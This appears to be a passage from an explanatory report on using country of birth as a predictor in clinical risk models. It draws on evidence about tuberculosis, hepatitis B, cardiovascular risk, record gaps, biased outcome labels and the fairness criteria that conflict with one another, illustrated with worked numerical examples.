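In every group, the rate is 5 to 17 times higher among people born abroad. Differences in ancestry within a row, such as those between a Black immigrant from Ethiopia and a Black American from Georgia, can't plausibly account for that. A model with race as its only predictor would give every Asian patient the overall Asian rate of 13.6, which is ten times too high for those born in the US and about 40% too low for those born abroad.

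Country of birth is only a rough indicator of whether someone has a tuberculosis infection. According to *Incident Tuberculosis among Recent US Immigrants and Exogenous Reinfection*, about 47% of people in the Philippines had a latent infection around the turn of the century. If 5 to 10% of infected people become ill during their lifetime, the average lifetime risk for someone born there would be roughly 2 to 5%. A skin or blood test would separate infected people, whose risk is 5 to 10%, from uninfected people, whose risk is near zero unless they are infected later.

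The risk also falls with time. Domaszewska, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Tuberculosis rates in migrants in low-incidence European countries*, calculated annual rates by country of birth. Among people born in Eritrea, the rate was 1,112 per 100,000 in the first year after arrival and 480 for all residents. For Georgia the figures were 713 and 131, while for India they were almost the same, 102 and 111. (The first-year figures come from seven destination countries and the others from 20, so the comparison is rough.)

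Settled migrants still matter despite the falling rate. Fischer and colleagues note that, among people born in high-incidence countries, recent US diagnoses were more often made ten or more years after arrival than in the first ten years, because there are far more long-settled migrants than new ones. Some of the later cases may also be new infections from visits home. *Recent Travel and Tuberculosis in Migrants* reports that a quarter of foreign-born patients had travelled abroad for over a month in the two years before diagnosis. Birthplace can't distinguish migrants who visit every summer from those who never go back, but a question about recent travel would.

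Migrants' children born in the new country share some of their parents' exposure to tuberculosis, because they live with people who may have the disease and may visit the same relatives. *The epidemiology of childhood tuberculosis in the Netherlands* reports 2012 rates of 37.8 cases per 100,000 among foreign-born children, 6.1 among the children of migrants and 0.5 among other Dutch children. A model that used only the child's own birthplace would group the children of migrants with other Dutch children, although their rate is 12 times as high. Migrant background is a better predictor here because it separates these two groups. *Higher Rate of Tuberculosis in Second Generation Migrants Compared to Native Residents* (Marx, Fiebig and colleagues, 2015) reports a gap in the same direction in Berlin.

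A model's weight for a country of birth will also go out of date as the disease becomes rarer there. *Projected Effects of Changing Global Tuberculosis Epidemiology on Mycobacterium tuberculosis Immunoreactivity Prevalence* estimates 29.7 cases a year per 100,000 new US immigrants from India in 2024 and projects 14.5 in 2050, with a wide uncertainty interval (6.8 to 41.9). It projects a similar fall for immigrants from China and Vietnam.

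Hepatitis B is a viral liver infection that people often catch at birth or in early childhood and then carry for life. CDC's *Screening and Testing for Hepatitis B Virus Infection* (2023) gives a prevalence of 3.1% among people in the US who were born abroad and 8.6% among those born in Africa. *Estimated prevalence of hepatitis B and C among immigrants in Canada* (Campeau, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.03% for immigrants and cites 0.68% for Canada's general population. The estimate is 0.91% for immigrants from countries where the infection is uncommon.

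For hepatitis B, the year of arrival matters more than the number of years since. Campeau and colleagues estimate that 7.01% of immigrants who arrived in Canada from higher-prevalence countries by 1990 carry the virus, compared with 3.94% of those who arrived between 2011 and 2021. Infant vaccination in the countries of origin is a likely reason for the difference. Campeau and colleagues calculated these figures by multiplying the number of immigrants from each country by the prevalence there, without testing anyone, so they assumed that birthplace is a good proxy rather than showing it.

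*Early detection of chronic hepatitis B and risk factor assessment*, a Belgian study, reports test results for 1,081 people of Turkish origin. Of those born abroad, 3.0% carried the virus, compared with 1.5% of those born in Belgium, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07). Only one of the seven Belgian-born carriers was born after 1987, in the generation that Belgium's infant vaccination programme should cover. According to CDC, 90% of babies born to the most infectious mothers catch the virus if they don't receive preventive treatment. Whether the risk passes to the next generation therefore depends largely on preventive care at birth. Since a blood test for the virus is cheap and accurate, birthplace is best used to decide whom to test.

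### Ancestry

Researchers can hold birthplace constant while ancestry varies by comparing people born in Suriname, a former Dutch colony in South America. Most Surinamese people in Amsterdam have either African or South Asian ancestry. In the HELIUS study, researchers could sort other participants by their own and their parents' birthplaces, but they had to ask Surinamese participants about their ancestry.

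Perini, Snijder and colleagues (2018), in *Ethnic disparities in estimated cardiovascular disease risk in Amsterdam, the Netherlands*, compared Surinamese participants of South Asian and African origin with Dutch participants, adjusting for age. Among men, the odds ratio for diabetes was 6.90 (interval 4.35 to 10.95) for those of South Asian origin and 3.10 (1.92 to 4.99) for those of African origin. The ratio of total to "good" cholesterol, where lower is healthier, was 0.52 higher than in Dutch men for men of South Asian origin and 0.26 lower for men of African origin. A model with "born in Suriname" as a predictor would give both groups the same weight. For cholesterol, that weight would be close to the Dutch value, which is too low for most men of South Asian origin and too high for most men of African origin.

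These differences can't be attributed to genes alone, because the communities also differ in diet and habits. For example, 46% of African Surinamese men smoked, compared with 36% of South Asian Surinamese men. But the cause often doesn't matter for a risk model. A blood sugar test detects diabetes whether genes or diet caused it, so a model that includes the test needs ancestry only to account for risk the test doesn't capture.

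Inherited risk doesn't decrease the longer a migrant lives in a new country, and children with two migrant parents inherit all of it. Birthplace fails most predictably as a proxy for this risk, as it did for the Australian-born daughter in the AUSDRISK example.

### Income, language and discrimination

Many migrants earn less than native-born people with the same education, and poorer people tend to have more heart disease. In a model that omits income, birthplace will therefore capture some of income's effect, by an amount that depends on the disease. For tuberculosis, genetic analysis of the bacteria gives a rough upper limit on the role of crowded housing after arrival. CDC attributes only 7% of cases among people born abroad to transmission within the previous two years, against 33% among the US-born. Such housing therefore can't explain most migrants' infections, although poverty could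 still make an old infection more likely to become active, for example through malnutrition.

Social position also varies a lot among people with the same origin. In the Belgian hepatitis study, people whose mothers had little education were more likely to show signs of past or present infection, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and whether the person was born abroad. Recording only that someone was "born in Turkey" misses that difference. Where records include income and occupation, as Sweden's do, these would replace birthplace fairly well as measures of social position. If migrants' earnings catch up, the part of the link between birthplace and risk that reflects social position should weaken with time, but some of the harm from growing up poor can last into adulthood.

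Birthplace is a poor proxy for language. Fischer and colleagues studied about 496,000 patients in Southern California whose recorded birthplace was a country with high tuberculosis rates. Only 37% preferred a language mainly spoken in such countries, and only 30% wanted an interpreter, so a model that used birthplace as a proxy for difficulty talking to a doctor would be wrong about most of them. The health system recorded language for nearly everyone but had no birthplace for 73% of its patients, so Fischer and colleagues used language to help predict birthplace.

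Poor access to care can make a disease worse, but it also makes the disease less likely to be recorded. In a Belgian study, 11 of the 26 people who tested positive for hepatitis B hadn't known they were infected. We can't tell from the study how many of the 11 had missed a diagnosis because of language, and many native-born carriers have no symptoms either. Perini and colleagues don't expect access to care to affect how well prevention works in different ethnic groups in the Netherlands, because the Dutch system is open to everyone. Where poor access does matter, its effect should shrink as immigrants learn the language and find a regular doctor, and most of their children will never have the problem.

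Discrimination is less well supported by evidence than most of the other pathways. *Perceived Discrimination, Psychological Distress and Cardiovascular Risk in Migrants in Spain* found that migrants who reported more discrimination had more psychological distress and higher cardiovascular risk, as indicated by high blood pressure and high cholesterol. The strength of the link varied somewhat by gender and ethnic origin. Stress could plausibly explain the link, but people who feel ill or unhappy may also be more likely to notice or remember bad treatment.

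Birthplace is an odd proxy for discrimination because employers and strangers react to skin colour, accent, names and clothes. A Black Spaniard born in Madrid may face much more discrimination there than a white Zimbabwean immigrant. An immigrant's accent can fade in twenty years, but their surname doesn't, and their children keep it. A questionnaire could ask patients about discrimination directly, but few clinics use one, and some patients would reasonably refuse to fill it in.

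### Who migrates, and what happens afterwards

Seriously ill people rarely move to another country to work, so emigrants tend to be healthier than the people who stay, a pattern called the healthy migrant effect. Suppose 10% of the adults in a country have some disease, and that they are half as likely to emigrate as the rest. Out of every 1,000 adults, 100 are ill and 900 are well. If 10% of the healthy adults leave, there are 90 healthy emigrants and 5 ill ones, so 5.3% of emigrants have the disease. Campeau and colleagues warn that this effect may have made their hepatitis estimates too high, because they applied the prevalence in each country of origin to the people who had left it.

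The effect is hard to measure because the result depends on how cases in the home countries are counted. *Tuberculosis incidence in foreign-born people residing in European countries in 2020* compared the tuberculosis rates of 85 migrant groups with rates in their countries of origin. When the comparison used the World Health Organization's estimates, which include cases that doctors never found, 48 groups had lower rates than people at home. That difference may reflect selection, or at least the benefit of leaving a place with a lot of tuberculosis. When the comparison used only reported cases for the home countries, 46 of the 85 groups had higher rates than people at home.

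Selection for good health also depends on why people moved. It should be strong for a nurse recruited from Manila, who had to pass a medical examination, and weak or absent for a refugee. Health on arrival would be the best replacement for birthplace as a measure of this selection, followed by reason for migration. The health advantage should shrink with age, because someone chosen for being healthy at 25 can still develop heart disease at 60. Even with this advantage, a group's average risk may not be low. Researchers in The Hague found that cardiovascular models predicted too few events in some groups with a migrant background.

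A popular idea is that migrants arrive healthy and gradually take on the habits and diseases of the new country. *CVD Risk Increases the Longer Immigrants Live in the US* (2025), an American College of Cardiology report on a conference study, supports this idea. A co-author, Krishna Moparthi, attributes the higher risk to prolonged exposure to American diets and lifestyles and wants clinicians to treat length of residence as a risk factor.

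Data from Amsterdam don't fit this pattern. In *Increased cardiovascular disease risk in international migrants is independent of residence duration*, Perini, Snijder and colleagues (2018) estimated ten-year cardiovascular risk for 8,672 HELIUS participants without cardiovascular disease. After adjustment for age, Surinamese, Moroccan and Turkish migrants had higher estimated risks than Dutch people, by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points among those who had lived in the Netherlands for 15 to 30 years and by 0.6 to 3.3 points among those who had been there longer. The gap was no smaller or larger for migrants who felt strongly oriented towards Dutch culture.

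This result has two limits. The researchers calculated risk from factors such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and did not count heart attacks. The comparison also starts 15 years after arrival, so it cannot distinguish a gap that existed on arrival from one that opened in the first decade and then stayed constant.

*A registry-based follow-up study, comparing the incidence of cardiovascular disease* counted cases in Denmark, and its results differ by country of birth. Turkish-born residents aged 45 to 60 who had lived in Denmark for 5 to 20 years had about half the rate of cardiovascular disease of those who had lived there longer (ratio 0.53, interval 0.35 to 0.78). For Pakistani-born residents aged 30 to 44, the ratio was 0.39 (0.20 to 0.77). Among people born in the former Yugoslavia, the more recent arrivals had the higher rate, though the difference could be due to chance.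 A single "years since arrival" weight for all migrants would be wrong for at least one of these groups.

Length of residence is itself a proxy, and it is hard to interpret because a person's age is their age at arrival plus their years of residence. Take two 50-year-old women born in Turkey, one of whom has lived in Denmark for 30 years and the other for 10. The first came at 20 and the second at 40, in different decades and perhaps for different reasons. Comparing them at the same age can't separate the effect of 20 more years in Denmark from that of 20 fewer in Turkey. Juárez, Honkaniemi and colleagues (2023), in *Is duration of residence a proxy for acculturation?*, reviewed 17 studies that had measured both length of residence and acculturation, meaning adoption of the new country's culture. For smoking, drinking, drug use, diet and exercise, most found no change or inconsistent changes.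 A developer who wants a model to account for smoking is therefore better off asking patients about it than relying on length of residence.

The date of arrival is still worth recording. It makes a large difference to tuberculosis risk, may matter for heart disease in some groups, and shows how many years of medical history the local records could contain.

### Gaps in the records

A hospital's record of a patient usually starts on the day the patient registers. A woman who moved from Manila last spring may have had diabetes for ten years, but if no local doctor has entered the diagnosis, most models treat her as not having diabetes.

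Suppose 100 recent arrivals include 20 people with diabetes, each with a 10% risk of a heart attack, and 80 without diabetes, each with a 5% risk. Local records show the diabetes in only 10 of the 20. Of the 90 patients with no diabetes code, 5 will have a heart attack on average, a rate of 5.6%. A model built on people with full records predicts 5% for all 90. It underestimates the group's average risk by only about 0.6 percentage points, but it predicts half the true risk for each of the 10 patients with unrecorded diabetes.

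If the developers then add birthplace as a predictor, the model will raise everybody's risk a little to make up the shortfall. Part of the weight for "born in the Philippines" would then stand for missing paperwork. It would be too small for the patients with unrecorded diabetes, unnecessary for the others, and out of date once their doctors had caught up. The length of the patient's local record is a better predictor for this purpose, and it works equally well for a native-born person who has just changed health systems. (Gillstedt and colleagues avoided much of the problem by leaving out recent migrants.)

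Records that lack a birthplace also tend to lack other information. In Fischer and colleagues' Southern Californian data, 31% of patients with a recorded birthplace had been tested for hepatitis B, compared with only 14% of patients without a recorded birthplace. A study of birthplace that uses only complete records therefore over-represents the patients whom doctors know most about.

Unrecorded departures also distort the data. A migrant who moves back home has little reason to tell the registry office, and if he dies there, the country he left may never record his death. Its register would still list him as alive and disease-free. In a hypothetical register, 1,000 foreign-born people are aged 65, but 50 of them have left the country. Over the next 25 years, 70% of the 950 actual residents die, which leaves 285. The register now lists 335 people aged 90, about 15% of whom no longer live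 in the country. If the true death rate at that age is 15% a year, the rate calculated from the register is 12.8%. The error grows with age because deaths remove actual residents from the register, while people who have left stay on it.

A model trained on such data would learn that being born abroad protects people from death. Unrecorded departures could account for some of the low mortality that migrants show in many registers, perhaps including that of the foreign-born African men in the Scottish study. The same pattern would appear if healthier people were more likely to migrate, or if migrants tended to go home when seriously ill. The size of the error is hard to establish because nobody recorded these departures. Some studies don't attempt a correction. *Migration and descent, adaptations to altitude and tuberculosis in Nepalis and Tibetans*, for example, calculated Australian tuberculosis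 rates by years since arrival without adjusting for deaths or departures. One remedy is to count people only while there is some sign that they are still in the country, such as a prescription, a tax return or a clinic visit, although this also drops healthy residents who never see a doctor.

Rates calculated from registers can also be too high. Domaszewska and colleagues point out that European tuberculosis registers include asylum seekers and undocumented migrants, while population statistics usually don't. If a country has 1,000 registered residents from Eritrea and another 1,000 Eritreans waiting for an asylum decision, and there are 10 cases among the 2,000, dividing by the registered residents alone gives a rate of 1,000 per 100,000, twice the true figure. The published rate for people born in Eritrea was 185 per 100,000 in Norway and 2,639 in Belgium. Differences in migration routes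 and screening may contribute to this gap, but a model that used the Belgian figure without adjustment would probably overestimate the risk for settled Eritreans in Belgium.

### When missed diagnoses become the label

The most awkward gap in the records is in the label, because developers use the label both to train and to check a model. For example, a disease might have a true risk of 20% among both native-born and foreign-born people, but doctors diagnose every case among the native-born and only 60% of cases among the foreign-born. For simplicity, birthplace is the only predictor in the model that separates patients. The threshold for a follow-up test is a predicted risk of 15%.

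| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Diagnosed cases | 200 | 120 |
| Risk the model learns | 20% | 12% |
| Offered the test | Everyone | Nobody |
| Observed/expected ratio, using diagnoses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Observed/expected ratio, using true cases | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The model learns a risk of 12% because 20% of foreign-born people have the disease and 60% of them have been diagnosed (0.6 × 20% = 12%). It therefore predicts 120 cases per 1,000 foreign-born people, which agrees perfectly with the recorded diagnoses in a calibration check. Yet all 200 people per 1,000 who have the disease go without the test, including the 80 undiagnosed people who need it most.

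A bigger dataset would only make the 12% figure more precise, and comparing error rates wouldn't settle the matter either. The false negative rate is 100% for the foreign-born and zero for the native-born, which should cause concern, but a defender of the model could reply that the foreign-born have a lower risk and cite the calibration figures as proof.

If the developers removed birthplace, the model would predict the pooled rate of 16% (320 diagnoses per 2,000 people) for everyone, and everyone would get the test. Checked against diagnoses, this version would seem to predict too much risk for foreign-born patients (a ratio of observed to predicted cases of 0.75) and too little for native-born patients (1.25). Checked against true cases, the ratio is 1.25 for both groups. Auditors who relied on diagnoses would therefore pass the model that denies foreign-born patients the test and criticise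 the one that offers it.

The error can also reinforce itself. If a hospital adopts the first model, it tests native-born patients and finds their disease, while foreign-born patients still aren't tested until they have symptoms. If the share of foreign-born patients' cases that doctors find then drops from 60% to 45%, the next version of the model will estimate their risk at 9%.

In the Belgian hepatitis study, 15 of the 26 people who tested positive (58%) already knew they were infected, which is close to the 60% in the example. Counting only earlier diagnoses would have put prevalence at about 1.4% instead of 2.4%. With so few cases, the true share of carriers who know could be anywhere from about 37% to 77%. The study also tested no comparison group of native Belgians, and the example depends on a difference between groups. If doctors missed 40% of cases in both groups, predictions would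 be too low for both, and lowering the threshold would fix the problem.

The study shows that finding the error requires testing people whether or not anyone suspects they are ill. Death is another useful check because doctors miss it less often than diabetes, though unrecorded departures are again a problem. Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, discuss the same kind of bias using sex as the example. If doctors underdiagnose chronic kidney disease in women, a model will underestimate women's risk. They suggest that predicting a different outcome may help for a while but may not fully solve the problem, and that better access to care comes first. The Swedish model for people with bipolar disorder, which predicts lower risk for the foreign-born, may have the same bias for birthplace.

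### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a misleading label concerns race, not country of birth. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developers wanted to find the sickest patients, so they trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, since sick people usually cost more and insurers have billing records.

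The researchers had scores and medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care, so they were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. Around that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above it, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would be 46.5% if equally sick patients had an equal chance of getting in.

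They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the company, they also tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Changing the label removed most of this excess because the hospital had a reasonable measure of health to use instead. That measure still came from diagnoses, so it would miss illness that no doctor had found.

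Within days of the study's publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding that it fix the program or stop using it. Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast from KFF, an American health policy organisation. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Removing race would not have helped here, because the program never used it as a predictor. The program ranked Black patients too low because of the outcome its developers had chosen to predict, and a model without birthplace could do the same to migrants whose care costs less than their illnesses would suggest.

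## Fairness criteria and the arithmetic of unequal error rates

Even when the label is perfect, people can disagree about whether a model is fair to migrants. If a disease is more common among foreign-born people, any model that makes mistakes will be unequal by some measure, so whoever checks it has to decide which inequalities matter.

### Four definitions of a fair model

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a patient has the outcome, R is the predicted risk, and D = 1 means R is at or above the threshold. G is the patient's group, native-born or foreign-born, and the vertical bar means "among patients with".

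- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every risk r and both groups. Predicted risks should match observed ones among native-born people and, separately, among foreign-born people.
- Equal false negative rates: P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = g) is the same for both groups. If the model misses 20% of native-born people with diabetes, it should also miss 20% of foreign-born people with diabetes.
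- Equalised odds: the false negative rates are equal, and so are the false positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). Healthy migrants should also be no more likely than healthy native-born people to get an unnecessary test.
- Equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = g) is the same for both groups. If 30% of native-born people get the offer of a test, 30% of foreign-born people should get it too, whatever their risk.

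Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and a weaker version, "equal opportunity", which in medicine usually means equal false negative rates. They wanted an alternative to equal selection rates, which they thought seriously flawed. A clinic could achieve equal selection rates by testing the native-born people at highest risk and the same share of foreign-born people picked at random. A perfect model would not produce equal selection rates if the disease was more common in one group. Tuberculosis is about 20 times as common among foreign-born people in the US as among those born there, so equal selection rates would mean testing far too many native-born people or far too few migrants.

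One advantage of equal selection rates is that checking them doesn't require recorded outcomes. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They consider measures of this kind more appropriate when the recorded outcomes reflect unequal access to care.

### Why healthy people in one group get more false alarms

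The base rate, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the two error rates (FNR and FPR) are tied together by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. Np of them have the outcome, and the model correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR). The other N(1 − p) don't have it, and the model wrongly flags N(1 − p) × FPR. Of all the people it flags, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV don't, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV:

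N(1 − p) × FPR = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any way of sorting people into two categories, including a doctor's hunch. Suppose a model has a PPV of 30% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, but the base rate is 10% among native-born people and 20% among foreign-born people.

| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
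|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Have the outcome | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 210 | 420 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 490 | 980 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 490 of 2,700 = 18% | 980 of 2,400 = 41% |

The foreign-born group has twice as many cases, so at the same PPV it also has twice as many false alarms, spread among fewer healthy people. A healthy foreign-born person is therefore more than twice as likely as a healthy native-born person to receive a false alarm.

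The developers can lower the foreign-born false positive rate to 18% only if the PPV or the false negative rate also changes. If they keep the false negative rate at 30%, the PPV for foreign-born people rises to 49%, so "high risk" means something different in each group. If they keep the PPV at 30%, the false negative rate rises to 69%. A smaller difference in base rates can have nearly as large an effect. In an example from Paulus and Kent, the base rates are 20% and 30%, and keeping the meanings of "high risk" and "low risk" the same in both groups raises the false positive rate from 20% to about 39%.

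*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that, among people who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that the program's PPV was the same for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the identity shows how: 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, so with equal PPVs the error rates had to differ.

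### Which criteria conflict

The identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the predicted risks themselves. They set three conditions: predicted risks should be calibrated within each group, the average predicted risk among people with the outcome should be the same in both groups, and the average among people without the outcome should also be the same in both groups. A model can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

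The reason fits in a few lines. Let x be the average predicted risk of people with the outcome, and y that of people without it. In a calibrated model, a group's average predicted risk equals its base rate, so

p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the last equation can hold for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0. The model then gives everyone with the outcome a risk of 100% and everyone else a risk of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

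Equalised odds also conflicts with equal selection rates. The share of a group that a model flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares are equal only when the model flags healthy people as often as sick ones, which makes it useless.

A calibrated model can happen to have equal error rates across groups at one threshold. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that it never can a misconception. The theorem rules out calibration together with identical distributions of predicted risk across groups among people with the same outcome. Calibration is also compatible with equal discriminative ability across groups.

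The numbers in the table can be adapted to show this. Suppose a second model has a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 18% in both groups, and gives each person one of two predicted risks:

| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| Higher predicted risk | 30% (700 people) | 49% (856 people) |
| Lower predicted risk | 3.9% (2,300 people) | 8.4% (2,144 people) |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

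In both groups, the outcome occurs at the predicted rates, so the model is perfectly calibrated within each. At a threshold of 15%, it also satisfies equalised odds. The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified remains, because the average predicted risk among people with the outcome is 22% for the native-born and 37% for the foreign-born. The PPVs also differ, which shows that calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPVs.

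The equal error rates depend on the threshold. At 40%, the same model would flag 70% of foreign-born people with the outcome and no native-born people. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a chosen threshold. In each group, the outcome rate must be at or above the threshold among the people the model flags and below it among the rest. Meeting this condition usually means making less accurate decisions than the data allow. The condition is easier to meet with more informative predictors, because the model then has fewer errors to distribute.

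### Does the patient want a high score?

Because the criteria conflict, someone has to choose among them, but medicine has no agreed way to do so. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports several: calibration, AUROC, both error rates and both predictive values.

Paulus and Kent think the choice depends on the decision. Some predictions are "polar", meaning that one result is better for every patient. If a programme has 100 places and 300 people could benefit, all 300 want a high score, and giving a place to one person means refusing another. Patients want a low score when a hospital uses it to decide whom to quarantine or commit against their will. In these cases people have competing claims, so Paulus and Kent consider fairness criteria relevant.

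Most clinical predictions are "non-polar", meaning that patient and doctor both want an accurate score rather than a high or low one. A patient deciding whether to take a statin, for example, could be harmed by either unnecessary treatment or missed treatment. Paulus and Kent argue that for these decisions it is enough for the model to be unbiased, and that developers should include race when it improves predictions. The economist Charles Manski goes further in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He treats race as another piece of information that may help to predict disease, and sees no need to show that it causes the disease before using it. Both arguments apply equally well to country of birth.

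A healthy migrant who has had a needless biopsy may not find this convincing, because 41% of healthy migrants in the first table get a false alarm, compared with 18% of healthy native-born people. But nobody knew he was healthy before the biopsy. If the model is calibrated and the threshold is sensible, his risk was high enough to justify the biopsy, as it would have been for a native-born man with the same predicted risk.

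The same number often informs both polar and non-polar decisions, which is a harder problem for Paulus and Kent. Their example is estimated kidney function, which doctors use to choose drug doses (non-polar) and to rank patients for transplants (polar). A tuberculosis score could likewise determine both who is offered a test and who has to isolate. A non-polar decision can also become polar if a clinic's budget is cut. Paulus and Kent acknowledge that polarity isn't always obvious and call their framework provisional. The framework still works if hospitals apply it to each use of a score separately, but a developer who doesn't know how hospitals will use the score can't do this in advance.

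For polar decisions, they describe two remedies. The first, which aims to treat individuals alike, is to keep race and its proxies out of the model and use only predictors with a well-established causal role. This would count against using birthplace in most models. The second, which aims to reduce inequality between groups, is to use whatever predicts best and then adjust the results, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. The choice between these aims cannot be made by calculation.

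### Judging the score before the decision

Petersen and colleagues prefer to judge a risk model separately from how people use it. A developer may not know the decision threshold, hospitals may change it, and a doctor may use the predicted risk without a fixed one. Error rates also involve hidden assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake is. They argue that a risk model's purpose is to estimate risk, so a fair model is about equally informative for every group.

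That requires both calibration and discriminative ability. A model that gave every foreign-born person a risk of 20% and every native-born person 10% would be perfectly calibrated in the first table, but an individual patient would learn almost nothing from it. A high AUROC isn't enough either, because AUROC doesn't reflect the size of the predicted risks. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUROCs between groups only alongside a measure of calibration.

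A model that passes both tests can still distribute scarce places in a way that many people would call unfair. The second model in the previous example has perfect calibration and equal AUROCs, and native-born people make up a third of everyone with the outcome. If a programme fills its places in order of predicted risk, all of them go to foreign-born people when there are 700 places, but 45% go to native-born people when there are 1,556. A group's share therefore depends heavily on the number of places. Petersen and colleagues make the same point with a similar example, and found a related effect in Danish-led research on depression.

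They propose keeping prediction and allocation separate. The model should predict risk as accurately as possible, and the hospital can then openly adjust the ranking if it wants each group to have a certain share of places. In the example, reserving a third of the 700 places for native-born people would reduce the number of people in the programme who have the outcome from about 343 to 299. Whether that is worthwhile is for the hospital and its patients to decide. Distorting the predicted risks to get the same result would hide this reduction and mislead anyone who used the predictions for something else.

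Equal AUROCs may also be an unrealistic goal. Matos and colleagues note that performance can vary naturally between groups, and suggest setting a minimum standard for every group instead. Petersen and colleagues found that the usual measures of calibration error come out higher in small groups even when the model is equally well calibrated for them. If the data include few people born in Ghana, an auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is less well calibrated for them.

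### Counting benefits and harms

A third approach asks how much good a model's decisions do. Its standard measure is net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by how much they matter:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)] / N

Here t is the threshold and t/(1 − t) is the odds at that threshold, so at a threshold of 10% each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. In the first table, where the threshold is 15%, the net benefit is equivalent to finding 41 cases per 1,000 native-born people and 82 per 1,000 foreign-born people with no false positives. By this measure the foreign-born gain twice as much from the model, although their false positive rate is 41%.

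This comparison is a bit misleading, because a group with more disease has more to gain. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does most harm where the disease is most common. They therefore propose a version that starts from the group's existing health:

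subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

λ measures how well the treatment works, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully effective. A group with no disease scores 1.

They tested the idea on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with a model that refers people to a lifestyle programme if their five-year risk of diabetes is 15% or more. They compared participants by ethnicity, not birthplace. With no programme, the score was 9,801 out of 10,000 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48 points (interval 32 to 66). Randomly assigning 5% of people to the programme narrowed it by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. Critics of equality-based criteria call this "levelling down", and a measure of the gap alone can't detect it.

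If there are enough places, each group can have the model that suits it best, but if places are short, helping the worst-off group may reduce overall benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined lung cancer screening in which at most 3% of people could be scanned, and compared different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of participants and everyone else. The most deprived group's score was 4.2 points per 10,000 higher under the best option for them than under the worst, while overall benefit varied by only 0.8, so favouring the worst-off group had little effect on overall benefit, at least in this case.

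In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue that net benefit is too simple because it leaves out what happens after the first decision and can't represent aversion to risk. They studied UTICalc, which estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. If the estimate is 2% or more, doctors should take a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. An early version included whether the child was Black, and a later one replaced race with earlier infections and how long the fever had lasted. The gap in true positive rates between Black children and others was 44 percentage points in the early version and 14 in the later one.

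Anderson and colleagues then followed each child through a decision tree that covered the catheter, antibiotics and drug resistance, and gave each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The average value hardly changed (0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without). The gap between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They conclude that the new version made the predictions fairer but not the outcomes.

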